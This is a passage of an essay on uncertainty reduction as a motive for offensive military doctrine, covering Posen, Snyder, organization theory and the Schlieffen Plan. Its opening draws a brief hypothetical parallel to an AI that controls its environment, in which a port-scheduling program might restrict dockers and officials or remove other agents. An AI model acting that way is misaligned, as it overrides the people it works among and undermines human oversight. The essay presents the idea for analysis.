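# Uncertainty Reduction as a Motive for Offensive Doctrine and for AI Control of the Environment

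## The basic terms: doctrine, initiative and uncertainty

Uncertainty reduction means making outcomes easier to predict. Scholars of war and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have both proposed it as a motive for aggressive behaviour, even without greed or hatred. The political scientists Barry Posen and Jack Snyder each argued in 1984 that armed forces tend to favour attack, partly because the side that moves first can impose its plan and avoid being surprised. Some writers on AI argue that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to make its surroundings predictable, by removing other agents if necessary. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means.

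Suppose a general has orders to keep an enemy army out of a province. Scouts report troops gathering across the border, but he cannot tell where or when they will cross, or whether they will cross at all. He can wait and respond, or he can cross first, at a time and place his staff have rehearsed, so that the enemy has to respond to him. Now suppose a computer program runs a port, with the single goal of getting containers onto ships on time. Dockers, customs officers and haulage firms disrupt its schedule in ways it cannot predict, and it might come closer to its goal by limiting what they are free to do. The general may also care about his promotion and his army's budget, but the program has no such interests. The arguments about offensive doctrine and AI control both depend on whether the mission alone would push the general towards attack or the program towards control, and both use terms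 that need defining.

### Doctrine and initiative

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen defines grand strategy as a state's theory of how it can best "cause" security for itself. Military doctrine is the part of grand strategy that covers which military forces to use and how to use them. It reflects what officers, and to a lesser extent civilian leaders, judge to be possible and necessary in war. An analyst can infer much of it from the weapons a force buys.

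Posen sorts doctrines by what they aim to do to the adversary. An offensive doctrine aims to disarm him by destroying his forces. Posen's example is the German Blitzkrieg, which combined tanks, motorized infantry and aircraft to win quickly. A defensive doctrine aims to deny the adversary his objective, as the French tried to do between the world wars with the policies now associated with the Maginot Line of border fortifications. A deterrent doctrine aims to punish an aggressor by increasing his losses. Posen's example is Switzerland in the early 1980s, which had little hope of keeping a large invader out of much of the country, so it built an army that could make both invasion and occupation painful.

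None of these categories determines why a state would fight. A government content with its borders can hold an offensive doctrine because its generals think that destroying the enemy's army is the surest way to protect those borders. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, Posen remarks that striking first is tempting "even if the state is a status quo power". Neighbours seldom assume that such a state has peaceful aims. Military preparations are hard to hide and intentions are hard to see, so governments tend to judge one another by their capabilities. Posen observes that Arab states inferred malign intent from Israel's offensive doctrine, and that the United States and the Soviet Union drew the same inference from each other's ability to strike nuclear forces. He concludes that offensive doctrines make arms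 races and wars more likely, whatever the aims of the states that hold them.

A side has the initiative when it chooses the time, place and method of fighting and the other side must react. An attacker usually has it at the outset, but having the initiative is not the same as having an offensive doctrine, and neither guarantees success. In the summer of 1940 the German air force chose when and where to raid Britain, and Keith Park, who commanded the fighters covering the approaches to London, had to respond to each raid as it came. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe the dispute over whether he should break up raids before they reached their targets or wait, gather a larger force and shoot down more aircraft. The Germans lost the battle despite having the initiative. A defender can also seize the initiative by counter-attacking at a point of its choosing.

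The standard scenario is the course of battle that a force has planned and trained for. A force that has the initiative uses it to try to impose this scenario on the enemy. In the words of the notes, a force wants to "operate" its own doctrine and prevent the enemy from operating his.

### What a decision-maker can be uncertain about

*Coping with Uncertainty* (Lipshitz and Strauss, 1997) lists fourteen definitions of uncertainty and related terms from three decades of research on decisions. It finds that writers used the same term for different things and also used different terms for the same thing. For the general and the port program, the most important distinction is what the uncertainty is about.

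Some uncertainty is about facts, such as where the enemy's reserves are, whether a bridge will bear a tank, or whether bombing a railway will slow the army that depends on it. Finding out such facts may take a lot of effort, but it does not change them, so an engineer can inspect a bridge without making it weaker.

Uncertainty about other people's choices is different. The enemy commander may not have decided yet, and he may change his mind once he learns what the general has done. He also hides what he can and plants false reports, which makes even good information suspect. People on the general's own side can create this uncertainty too. In May and June 1940, Churchill kept pressing Hugh Dowding, the head of Britain's Fighter Command, to send squadrons to France, though Dowding wanted them for the defence of Britain.

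Armed forces are also uncertain whether their own plans, equipment and people will work in battle. Fay (2016), in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, summarizes a later article in which Posen traces military uncertainty to five sources, and picks out two as particularly important: armed forces get few chances to practise realistically, and their job is to destroy another organization that is trying to destroy them. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe the passage from peace to war as especially frightening for this reason, and cite the American army at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia and the French army in May 1940.

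Reducing one kind of uncertainty need not reduce another. Huff, Milliken and colleagues (2016), in *A Conversation on Uncertainty in Managerial and Organizational Cognition*, return to Frances Milliken's 1987 distinction between uncertainty about what the environment will look like, what it will mean for one's own organization, and how to respond. Milliken points out that uncertainty about the meaning may be greatest when uncertainty about the environment is least. Managers who are sure that robots are coming may have little idea how robots will affect their firm. Similarly, a general who has captured the enemy's orders knows that an attack will come at dawn but not whether his conscripts will hold their ground.

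### Learning, shielding and controlling

A decision-maker can make outcomes more predictable by learning, such as by sending out scouts, asking for advice, or waiting for reports before deciding. Learning changes what he knows but leaves the world mostly unchanged.

Shielding reduces the effects of a disturbance without acting on its source. Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967. By 1973 Egypt had built concrete shelters for its aircraft, and Posen credits them with discouraging a repeat. The shelters didn't help Egypt predict when Israeli jets might come, but they made the timing matter less. Egypt itself attacked first in 1973, so protective measures are no more reliable a guide to political aims than offensive ones.

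Controlling uncertainty means acting on its source so that fewer things can happen. Lipshitz and Strauss call this "an entirely different approach" from the tactics that process information. Their examples, which come from business, are buying up a critical supplier, signing a long-term contract and disciplining competitors. Control can range from an agreement that both parties welcome to the elimination of one of them, so a reason to control something is not necessarily a reason to destroy it.

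Whether shielding counts as reducing uncertainty depends on how uncertainty is defined. Lipshitz and Strauss define it as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action, and they class stockpiling and similar buffers as ways of acknowledging doubt rather than reducing it. If uncertainty means unpredictable outcomes, shielding does reduce it. A factory manager with three months of parts in stock can forecast next week's output, even though he can't forecast the next delivery any better than before.

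Lipshitz and Strauss asked 102 students at the Israeli army's staff college, most of them male officers between captain and lieutenant colonel, to write about a decision they had made under uncertainty during their service. They identified 122 pairings of an uncertainty with a response. Officers filled gaps with working assumptions in 22.1 per cent of these and collected more information in 11.5 per cent. In another 21.3 per cent they prepared a specific answer to a possible bad outcome, which Lipshitz and Strauss call "preempting", though it does not mean striking first. Officers relied on doctrine or standard procedures in only six cases, or 5 per cent. The coding list of twelve tactics had no entry for controlling the surroundings, so the study did not measure how often these officers tried to do so. The officers wrote from memory, and Lipshitz and Strauss doubt that the accounts describe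 the events accurately. They offer them as evidence of how officers think about uncertainty.

### Why organizations steady their surroundings

Organization theorists arrived at the idea of control by studying routine. A large organization runs on procedures that its managers settle in advance and teach to newcomers. A procedure works when the situation resembles the one it was designed for. When the situation changes too much, managers can rewrite the procedure, which is slow and wastes earlier training, or they can try to make the situation fit the procedure.

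Writing about business firms in 1963, Richard Cyert and James March argued that organizations avoid plans that depend on predicting uncertain events and put their effort into plans that "can be made self confirming through some control device" (quoted in Lipshitz and Strauss). For example, a firm that has signed up its buyers for the year has little need to forecast demand. The standard scenario is the same type of plan, because its prediction comes true if the force can impose the scenario. Cyert and March also noticed an easier way to depend less on prediction, which is to prefer short-term goals and quick feedback.

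James Thompson gives the fullest statement in *Organizations in Action* (1967), which treats handling uncertainty as the central problem of organizations. His key idea is the technical core, the part of an organization that does its productive work, such as an assembly line or the treatment of patients in a hospital. His examples include military combat teams. The core runs best when nothing unexpected reaches it, so the rest of the organization tries to seal it off. The methods listed in Nickols's *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (2019) include all three ways of reducing uncertainty. Organizations learn by forecasting changes, and they shield the core by surrounding it with buffers. Where they depend on a few powerful outsiders, they seek power over them through contracts, co-optation or coalitions. They also expand their own boundaries to take in any activity that would be a crucial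 contingency if outsiders ran it. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give a military example of this expansion, in which the American army worked for years on long-range rockets to hit Soviet reserves far behind the front, a service the air force had never quite offered it.

Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, rebuilt Thompson's reasoning in formal logic and checked the proofs with an automated theorem prover. In plain words, the central derivation runs:

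1. An organization judges its technical core by how rationally it performs, and tries to reduce uncertainty for any part that it judges in this way.
2. Influences from outside cause uncertainty in the core.
3. The organization has some control over the outside influences that reach its parts.
4. If an organization is trying to reduce something and has some control over a cause of it, it will try to reduce the cause.
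5. So the organization tries to reduce the outside influences themselves.

Step 4 goes from wanting predictability to acting on the surroundings to get it. The premise is too strong as it stands because it leaves out cost. A manager who could end late deliveries by buying the supplier may find that a bigger warehouse is cheaper. The proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, but how far real organizations satisfy those premises is an empirical question.

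Kamps and Pólos also found a limit that Thompson had not explained. His propositions fail for very small organizations, such as a family firm whose owner also works the machines, because nobody shields the core from outside shocks. A single commander or a single machine is more like the family firm than a large corporation, so Thompson's reasoning does not automatically apply to them, though another argument might reach the same conclusion.

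Not all theorists think uncertainty should be eliminated. Gibbons and Chang (1995), in *Defining Uncertainty*, contrast Cyert, March and Thompson with writers who recommend creating uncertainty to confuse competitors. A commander in war has reason to follow both pieces of advice, reducing his own uncertainty while increasing the enemy's.

### Goals, expected utility and the mission

A goal-directed agent, which may be a person, an organization or a program, chooses actions by their expected effects on a goal rather than by routine. Lipshitz and Strauss take from March a distinction between deciding by consequences and deciding by role. Deciding by consequences means comparing what each alternative would lead to and how much those results are worth, while deciding by role means identifying the kind of situation and what a person in one's position does in it. Among the Israeli officers, 65.7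 per cent of doubts were of the kind that trouble role-based decisions and 32.8 per cent were about consequences. None of the accounts showed an officer putting numbers on his uncertainty.

Expected utility is the standard formula for deciding by consequences. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The officers' accounts suggest that the formula describes soldiers' decisions at work rather poorly, but it is still the usual way to judge what an agent with a given goal would have reason to do.

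Say an officer must get food to a besieged town. The mountain road will certainly deliver 60 tonnes. The valley road will deliver 100 tonnes with probability 0.7, and nothing with probability 0.3. If every tonne is worth the same, then:

- Mountain road: 1 × 60 = 60
- Valley road: (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 0) = 70

The valley road is the better choice, although its outcome is much harder to predict. The ranking reverses, with the same roads, if the goal changes so that the town will surrender unless it gets 50 tonnes and has no use for more. If survival has a value of 1 and surrender a value of 0, the mountain road has an expected utility of 1 and the valley road 0.7. Predictability raises expected utility only to the extent that the goal makes it useful.

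Mission optimization means choosing whatever best achieves the assigned goal, and valuing one's own standing or survival only insofar as it serves that goal. An officer who decided this way would hand the convoy to a rival service if that service's drivers were more likely to get through. He would still protect his own trucks because the town needs the food they carry, but he would give them up as soon as losing them served the town better.

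Organizational interest is whatever benefits the force as an institution, such as autonomy, budget and prestige, whether or not it helps the mission. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give a reason to expect a lot of it in armed forces. Doctors and lawyers can change clients and sometimes countries, but an officer can sell his skills only to his own government, so he has an unusually large stake in the size and wealth of the institution that employs him. Such an officer and a pure mission optimizer might order the same attack, and an observer could not tell from the attack alone which of them had ordered it.

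## Why attacking first is said to reduce uncertainty

Posen and Snyder offer a reason for attacking that would appeal both to an officer who thinks only of his mission and to one who also thinks of his army's budget. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Combat is more uncertain than almost any other organized activity.
2. To act together in combat, armed forces depend on routines they have rehearsed.
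3. Those routines fail when the enemy dictates events.
4. A force with the initiative can carry out its own plan and keep the enemy from carrying out his, and attacking first is the surest way to get the initiative.
5. So armed forces prefer offensive doctrines.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen argues that attacking reduces uncertainty because it helps a force fight the kind of battle it has prepared for. A force can't train for every possible battle, so it trains for a few standard scenarios. It can count on fighting one of them only if it makes the enemy fight it too, and attacking is the most direct way to do that. *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive* (Carter 1998), a thesis by an American air force major, lists greater size, more money and more autonomy as the other attractions Posen saw in offensive doctrines. These benefits would exist even if attacking did nothing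 to make battle predictable.

Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, argues that the staff officers who write war plans prefer to attack because an offensive plan requires the least improvisation. A staff can decide months ahead which corps will be on which road on the tenth day of a war if it also chooses when the war starts. A staff planning a defence has to leave parts of the plan open because they depend on what the enemy does.

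According to Carter, Snyder's book *The Ideology of the Offensive* sorts the influences on strategy into rational calculation, motivated bias and doctrinal simplification. Motivated bias comes mainly from organizational interest. Snyder puts the wish to reduce uncertainty under simplification, along with a large organization's need for shared beliefs it can teach. So in his scheme, an army could favor attack for the sake of predictability even if no one in it was seeking money or rank.

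Posen returned to the subject in a 2016 essay on doctrine. He describes the armed forces' golden rule as "do unto others as they would do unto you, but do it first", but he gives far more space to uncertainty and to why forces want a stable, agreed way of fighting at all. A defensive doctrine could also be stable and agreed. He adds that doctrine writers have to satisfy politicians, taxpayers and recruits as well as commanders, and that where threats seem distant they may write more about peacekeeping or disaster relief than about combat. The essay therefore strongly supports the claim that forces need doctrine, but gives weaker support to the claim that the doctrine will be offensive.

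### What makes combat uncertain

Armed forces are the only formal organizations that exist to destroy one another directly, and Posen derives most of the uncertainty of combat from this. A firm that misjudges its market usually has time to notice, whereas the Japanese navy lost all four of its operational fleet carriers, the largest type of aircraft carrier, in a single day at Midway in 1942. Battlefield reports come from people in danger and reach headquarters in fragments. A commander sometimes has to fight just to find out what is in front of him, which is itself a reason to attack, at least on a small scale.

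This reasoning is hard to dispute, but much of the uncertainty in war has little to do with who moves first. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, used the word friction for the difficulty of getting anything done on a battlefield, and Posen notes that friction is present even when the enemy is barely resisting. On 25 July 1944, during preparations for a breakout in Normandy, American bombs fell short, killing 112 American soldiers, including General Lesley McNair, and wounding 490. During the invasion of Sicily the year before, the American navy had shot down 23 transport aircraft full of American paratroopers. In both cases, the Americans were attacking at a time and place of their own choosing. The initiative reduced their uncertainty about where the enemy would strike, but not about what their own bombers and gunners would do. An attacker may even suffer more friction than a defender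 because he has to move more.

Posen's point about the frightening transition from peace to war suggests why attacking first might reduce uncertainty. A force that attacks first chooses when to make that transition. It can bring its units up to strength, rest them and tell them what will happen in the morning, while the defender may have to go to war half asleep. If the worst uncertainty comes at the start, removing it could be worth a good deal of friction later.

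### Routines, and what breaks them

Modern forces depend on routine because their parts depend on one another. Tanks need fuel, guns need someone to find targets, and all of them need contact with headquarters. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's main army headquarters used its radios as little as possible so that American listening equipment couldn't find it. Posen writes that the headquarters stayed hidden, but that the army it was supposed to command more or less disintegrated.

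It is less clear how closely soldiers need to follow a rehearsed plan. The Israeli officers whom Lipshitz and Strauss questioned seldom mentioned relying on doctrine or standard procedures. Fleischmann (2015), in *Operational Initiative in Theory and Doctrine*, traces a long tradition of relying on subordinates to improvise. James Mercur, who taught at West Point around 1900, told commanders to trust their juniors to carry out the general plan in their own way. In current American doctrine, "individual initiative" means the willingness to act when orders are missing or no longer fit. An army that trains its lieutenants like this suffers less when the plan goes wrong. But Fleischmann also warns against expecting too much of them. A bold lieutenant can adapt a plan to the ground in front of him, but he can't keep a corps moving once it has run out of supplies. Armies depend on routine to varying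 degrees, probably most in large operations that combine many kinds of unit.

The claim that an enemy can break these routines by dictating events is old. Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss-born general who wrote on Napoleon's methods, held that the army on the defensive is "always obliged to regulate its movements by those of the enemy". The best modern example is probably France in 1940. The Germans destroyed the better half of the French army in about six weeks, and Posen attributes much of their success to the disruption caused by fast, deep armoured attacks. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner, whom Fleischmann cites, calls the resulting state of mind "repair-service behavior". People who can only deal with the immediate problem lose track of whether they are making progress and miss problems that will be critical later.

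But a routine can be built around somebody else's choices. A fire brigade never decides where the next fire will be, yet it runs almost entirely on drill, with instructions for which engines to send if the alarm comes from a particular street. The British air defences of 1940 worked in a similar way. They were designed for an enemy who chose the time and place of a raid. Radar detected the raid, and controllers directed fighters towards it. Carter notes that German planners did not fully understand how radar had strengthened the defence. The Germans dictated events in the sense that they decided when to attack, but the British still carried out their routine.

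A defender on land can also rehearse on the ground where he expects to fight, while an attacker has to practise somewhere else. The defender can measure ranges, lay mines, bury telephone lines and walk the route his reserves will take. Before 1914 the German army enlarged its railways opposite the Belgian border, but it couldn't enlarge the Belgian ones or reliably stop a retreating enemy from blowing them up.

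Carter agrees with Snyder that attacking generally permits more detailed planning, because a force that has seized the initiative can more easily forecast what it will need. The planners of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq could work out the first 72 hours in great detail well before the war began. But Carter adds that a defence sometimes doesn't need much planning, and cites the First World War as an example. The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to how predictable the battle will be. Attack plans may be long because so many things have to go right at the same time. A battalion holding a trench might have only a two-page plan but still be able to predict very well what it will do the next day.

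The argument for attacking first is still persuasive when the defender can't tell in advance which conditional instructions he will need, or when the attack moves so fast that he is always still carrying out the previous instruction when he needs the next. This describes France in 1940 fairly well, and much better than it describes Britain a few months later.

### Whether attacking wins the initiative

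Fleischmann surveys what military theorists have meant by the initiative and defines it as a form of control over adversaries and events. He says it depends on having a positive aim, anticipating what will happen, and having more freedom of action than the enemy. This definition is close to Posen's picture of a force that carries out its own doctrine and stops the enemy from carrying out his. But Fleischmann finds that defenders can meet these conditions as well as attackers. The British theorist Basil Liddell Hart recommended that defenders wait for the attacker to move and then hit him while he is moving, which he called a "counter-stroke". Jomini himself praised Frederick the Great and Wellington for taking the initiative during defensive wars.

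Attacking first may also fail to win the initiative. In January 1991 an Iraqi mechanized division attacked the Saudi border town of Khafji. The Iraqis picked the time and place, but the American-led coalition saw them coming, moved its own forces and defeated them. Fleischmann quotes a remark, apparently from a letter by Clausewitz, that "only when surprise is present does the initiative confer an advantage". Without surprise, according to the remark, moving first is a disadvantage, as it is in card games, presumably because the player who leads has shown his card. Surprise may now be harder to achieve. An article in War on the Rocks notes that American sensors found even small enemy formations at night and in sandstorms during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that an attacker who masses his troops makes them easier to find.

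Posen and Snyder could accept all of this and still say that attack is the most common way to gain the initiative. A defender who plans a counter-stroke has to survive the first blow and then recognize the right moment, which he can't schedule in advance. The attacker has a real advantage at the opening as long as he can hide his intentions. Simple arithmetic helps to separate this advantage from what happens afterward.

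### Counting the possible battles

Suppose an army can attack along any one of four routes, and the defender thinks them equally likely. Information theory measures his uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and *n* equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ *n* bits. The defender therefore has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the route. He would need two answers to identify it, first whether it is one of the two northern routes and then which of the remaining two it is. The attacker has no uncertainty about the route because he has already chosen it.

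Suppose the battle that follows has two phases, and in each the defender can hold his ground, fall back or counter-attack. If the attacker thinks these equally likely each time, he faces 3 × 3 = 9 possible sequences of responses, or log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits of uncertainty. He was less uncertain than the defender about the opening move, but he is more uncertain about the battle as a whole than the defender was about the route.

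Whether attacking or waiting leaves a general less uncertain depends on what each side can do later. The table gives his uncertainty in several versions of the example, assuming he knows how he would respond to each enemy move.

| What the general does | What he cannot foresee | Possible histories | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Which of four routes the enemy takes | 4 | 2.0 |
| Waits | The route, then which of three follow-up moves the enemy makes | 12 | 3.6 |
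| Attacks | Which of three responses the enemy makes, twice | 9 | 3.2 |
| Attacks | The same, but each time one response has probability 0.8 and the others 0.1 each | 9 | 1.8 |
| Attacks | The enemy's response in the second phase only, because the first blow paralyses him | 3 | 1.6 |

(When possibilities are not equally likely, the uncertainty is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 this is about 0.92 bits for each phase.)

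Waiting is more predictable than attacking if the enemy can choose only his route, but less predictable if he can also choose what to do after he has broken in. Attacking looks best against an enemy whose responses are well known. Here the claim that forces depend on routine supports Posen's argument, because an enemy who sticks to his drill is easier to predict. Attacking also looks good if the first blow leaves the enemy unable to respond. The Soviet theorist Mikhail Tukhachevsky hoped to achieve this with rapid strikes deep behind the front, since surprise alone wears off.

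Operation Michael, the German offensive of March 1918, shows that an attacker can control the opening of a battle about as completely as possible and still face uncertainty later. According to the Dupuy Institute, a research group that studies the history of combat, 74 German divisions broke into a British-held sector, advanced up to 40 miles and captured more than 75,000 men. The British and French then brought up reserves by rail, which the Germans could not prevent, and stopped the advance in early April before it achieved its strategic aim.

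A defender can also reduce his 2 bits of uncertainty without attacking. A scout who rules out two of the four routes leaves him with 1 bit, and so does a minefield that closes two of them. If he can see the whole attacking army gathering on one road, he has no uncertainty left about the route, while the attacker still faces nine possible histories.

None of these figures accounts for the stakes. Nine possible histories that all end in victory should trouble a general less than two that include a rout, and how much he should give up for predictability depends on his goal. The count also treats early and late uncertainty alike, though a staff may have good reason to care more about the early kind. Uncertainty about the first morning spoils the timetable on which everything else depends. By the third week, commanders have some experience of the enemy and have had a chance to adapt. Napoleon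 prepared for this later uncertainty by making plans with many branches, a method he had learned from the French general Pierre-Joseph de Bourcet. The arithmetic therefore narrows Posen and Snyder's claim without refuting it. Attacking first reliably reduces uncertainty about how the fighting will begin, but whether it reduces uncertainty about how the fighting will go depends on the enemy.

### From predictability to a preference

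A general who is sure that attacking would make the battle more predictable might still have other reasons to hold back. In the First World War, the British and German battle fleets both faced extreme uncertainty, since a few hours of bad luck could destroy ships that had taken years to build. Churchill said that Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet, was the only man who could lose the war in an afternoon. According to Posen, fear of such losses made both fleets so cautious that they fought only one significant engagement, at Jutland in 1916. Reluctance to fight is a sensible response to the uncertainty of combat, but the five-step argument leaves it out.

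Soldiers may also dislike a defensive doctrine even when it gives them plenty to rehearse. In the late 1970s General William DePuy wrote a new doctrine for the American army, which was preparing to face Soviet tanks in Central Europe. It set out in detail how to use tanks and anti-tank missiles to destroy as many enemy vehicles as possible, but included little on manoeuvre or counter-offensives. Posen considers it a reasonable response to the problem. Many officers resisted it anyway, partly because it didn't match their idea of war. If they had wanted only predictability, such a detailed scheme should have partly satisfied them.

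The preference for attacking has several other explanations. Carter gives the simplest one, that offence works, since an army that wants to take something has to attack eventually, however strong the defence is. Van Evera writes in *The Cult of the Offensive* that before 1914 both civilians and soldiers in Europe assumed that the attacker had the advantage. People who believe this have a reason to attack whether or not attacking reduces uncertainty.

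Uncertainty could also encourage attack in a different way from the one Posen describes. According to Carter's summary of Snyder's book, more ambiguous evidence leaves more room for a strategist's existing bias. A staff that already favours the offensive can more easily keep favouring it when nobody can prove that it will fail. Uncertainty would then help explain the offensive doctrine even if attacking does nothing to reduce uncertainty. If officers attack to escape uncertainty, good intelligence about the enemy's plans should make them more willing to wait, but if uncertainty merely protects a bias, the intelligence that matters is about whether attacks succeed.

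### Schlieffen and the elder Moltke

The German army before the First World War is the most famous case for the argument and also the hardest, because two of its chiefs of staff faced much the same uncertainty and drew different conclusions. Helmuth von Moltke the elder, who had directed the victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, rejected the idea that anyone could plan a whole campaign in advance. The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy is a loose version of his view. Snyder holds him responsible for teaching the general staff to think in terms of short preventive wars. But by the 1890s he believed that the defence had the advantage in combat, and in 1890 he proposed dividing the army equally between the French and Russian fronts and standing on the defensive.

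Alfred von Schlieffen became chief of staff in 1891 and tried to plan the whole campaign. He thought he could predict that Russia would need about two months to deploy its army fully, which would give Germany time to send almost all its forces against France. By 1897 he had concluded that the attack would have to go through Belgium, because the country around Alsace-Lorraine was too narrow and too easy to defend. (The French could in principle have drawn the same conclusion and become less uncertain about the route.) In the full version of 1905, the bulk of the German army was to take Belgium and northern France in three or four weeks, encircle Paris, and then cross Germany to fight the Russians.

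The Schlieffen Plan was a standard scenario on an enormous scale, and Snyder treats the wish to have everything settled in advance as one of the reasons for it. Yet the plan didn't make the outcome predictable. In Snyder's account, Schlieffen and his successor, the younger Moltke, both recognized that supplies might not keep up, that invading neutral Belgium might bring in new enemies, that Russia might attack before Paris fell, that the French might move troops by rail against the German right wing, and that there might be too few German troops for the task. If, for illustration, each of these dangers had an independent 80 per cent chance of not occurring, the chance of avoiding all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

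Schlieffen's own war games indicated that France could defeat the offensive by using its railways to shift troops, as General Joseph Joffre did in 1914. Games held around the turn of the century suggested that even a small German force could hold off a French attack, which made a defence in the west look workable. In 1912, after Austria-Hungary complained about how little help it would get against Russia, the German staff tested a full attack in the east. In that game, the French overran the German defenders in Alsace-Lorraine before the attack on Russia could succeed. Snyder considers the game rigged, because the staff added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and cut the German defenders to an unrealistically low number. If he is right, officers who had earlier used the games to find out what would happen were now using them to protect a decision they had already made.

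The drafts of the plan changed in a similar way. Snyder finds that the later versions leave out the worries in the earlier ones, although nobody had solved the problems. In his 2016 essay Posen writes that doctrine creates "a fictive certainty about an inherently uncertain activity", and the phrase fits Schlieffen's plan well. The plan reduced uncertainty as Lipshitz and Strauss define it, which is doubt that holds up action. But it may have made the outcome harder to predict, because the war now depended on a long chain of events in other countries. Some of this false certainty could be useful to soldiers who have to march into danger, but a planner who believes it is in a worse position than one who doesn't.

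Most of the staff's officers accepted the plan's faults because they were convinced that every alternative was worse. A defensive war on two fronts would have left Germany waiting while its enemies completed their preparations, and some officers argued that the German economy could survive only a short war. A cautious planner could have chosen the gamble for these reasons. But according to Snyder, after 1891 the staff refused to consider the elder Moltke's defensive deployment, so it had done very little study of the main alternative it was rejecting. When the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 showed how strong defenders had become, Schlieffen concluded that attackers would have to try harder.

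The contrast between the two men suggests that the uncertainty of combat was not enough to produce an offensive plan. Snyder also cites the army's prestige and the absence of civilian control. *War Without Policy*, a study of Clausewitz and the German army from 1866 to 1914, describes recent scholarship that traces the army's preference for short, aggressive wars to Germany's exposed position and to the army's unusual relationship with the monarchy and the state. Exposure could on its own be a reason to attack, since a country with strong neighbours on two sides may want to deal with them one at a time.

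Historians also disagree about whether Germany ever had a Schlieffen plan in the usual sense. Terence Zuber has argued since 1999 that the 1905 memorandum was a plea for a larger army, written around divisions that didn't exist, and that the encirclement of Paris was never Germany's war plan. Terence Holmes, Annika Mombauer and others have disputed this. If Zuber is right, the memorandum is poor evidence of how German planners dealt with uncertainty, although the German army did attack first in August 1914 and went through Belgium.

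## Whether armed forces prefer the offensive, and for this reason

Posen and Snyder claim that armed forces prefer the offensive, partly because it reduces uncertainty. Someone could accept that forces have this preference but reject the explanation, because an army can have other reasons to attack. Showing that uncertainty was the cause would require more evidence, such as officers who gave it as their reason, or forces that became more offensive as they became less sure what the enemy would do.

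Even the claim that armed forces prefer the offensive needs a standard of comparison. Kimminau (2001), in *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy*, a dissertation by an American air force officer, complains that few studies of offence-minded soldiers answer the question "compared to what or whom?" He thinks the comparison with civilians matters most, because Snyder's argument requires soldiers to want offensive plans that their governments would not have chosen. The uncertainty argument requires only that an army prefer attack to defence because attack seems more predictable, even if its government is just as keen to attack.

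### France, Britain and Germany between the wars

Posen tested two theories against the doctrines of France, Britain and Germany in the 1920s and 1930s. Organization theory explains doctrine by the habits and interests of the armed forces. He predicted from it that forces left alone would adopt doctrines that were offensive, slow to change and badly matched to their government's political aims. Balance-of-power theory explains doctrine by the threats a country faces and the allies it can find. Civilians, on this theory, take more interest in doctrine as danger grows and push their forces towards whatever the situation requires, which may be attack or defence.

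The German case fits both theories. The army's Blitzkrieg was offensive, as organization theory predicts. But Hitler wanted conquests and Germany had potential enemies on both sides, so balance-of-power theory predicts an offensive doctrine too.

The leaders of the Royal Air Force wanted mainly to build bombers and attack the enemy's country. As the German threat grew in the later 1930s, ministers made them give priority to fighters. The airmen's preference matches organization theory, and the shift to fighters matches balance-of-power theory. The source of the preference is less clear. Many people in Britain, including civilians, believed that no defence could stop bombers. Long-range bombing was also the air force's best argument for staying independent of the army and the navy. Either would have been reason enough to favour bombing, even if the airmen had no wish for a predictable battle.

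The French case is the strongest evidence against an offensive bias, because the French army prepared to defend. Long (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Army Doctrine*, describes an army that kept learning from its last war. French generals had studied Napoleon and concluded that attack was the superior form of war. After 1914, German barbed wire and machine guns proved them wrong, and they decided that defence was superior. Posen gives more weight to France's position. France was weaker than Germany and needed British help, and a defensive army could hold out until help came without making France look like the aggressor.

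French doctrine also emphasized predictability. Officers prepared for what historians call the methodical battle, in which units moved in short, timed stages with artillery support while higher headquarters kept tight control. If these officers wanted to reduce uncertainty, they evidently thought defending could do it. The French case is therefore evidence against a universal preference for attack, but it is consistent with a desire for predictability.

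Posen concluded that balance-of-power theory explained more than organization theory, although he thought organization theory still predicted a fair amount of what soldiers did. According to Kimminau, Posen thought his cases only weakly supported the idea that armed forces have an offensive bias that civilians restrain.

Kimminau also objects to how Posen looked for that bias. When a force had a defensive doctrine, Posen looked for signs that civilians had wanted it and inferred that they had intervened, but he didn't look for such signs when the doctrine was offensive. Taken far enough, this procedure would make the claim impossible to disprove, because any offensive doctrine would count as evidence of what soldiers wanted and any defensive one as evidence of civilian intervention. The objection is weaker for Britain, where ministers plainly did overrule the airmen, than for Germany, whose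 dictator wanted an army that could attack.

### France and Russia before 1914

Snyder's comparison of France and Russia is a harder test of the uncertainty explanation, because both armies changed their plans within a few years. *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* dates France's turn to an all-out offensive to 1911 and Russia's to about 1912. Commanders in 1912 had much the same weapons and railways as in 1909, and knew about as little of what their enemies would do. The uncertainty of combat may have made these armies willing to attack, but it can't explain why they changed their plans when they did.

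Snyder traces the change in France to a long quarrel over conscription. Most French officers in the late nineteenth century were monarchists or Bonapartists. Republican politicians feared a coup and wanted to cut military service from seven years to three, while officers feared that the cut would ruin the army as a profession. Both sides agreed that only disciplined, long-serving troops could attack. The military writer Georges Gilbert saw that this belief helped the officers' case, because if France needed to attack, it needed the kind of army they wanted to keep.

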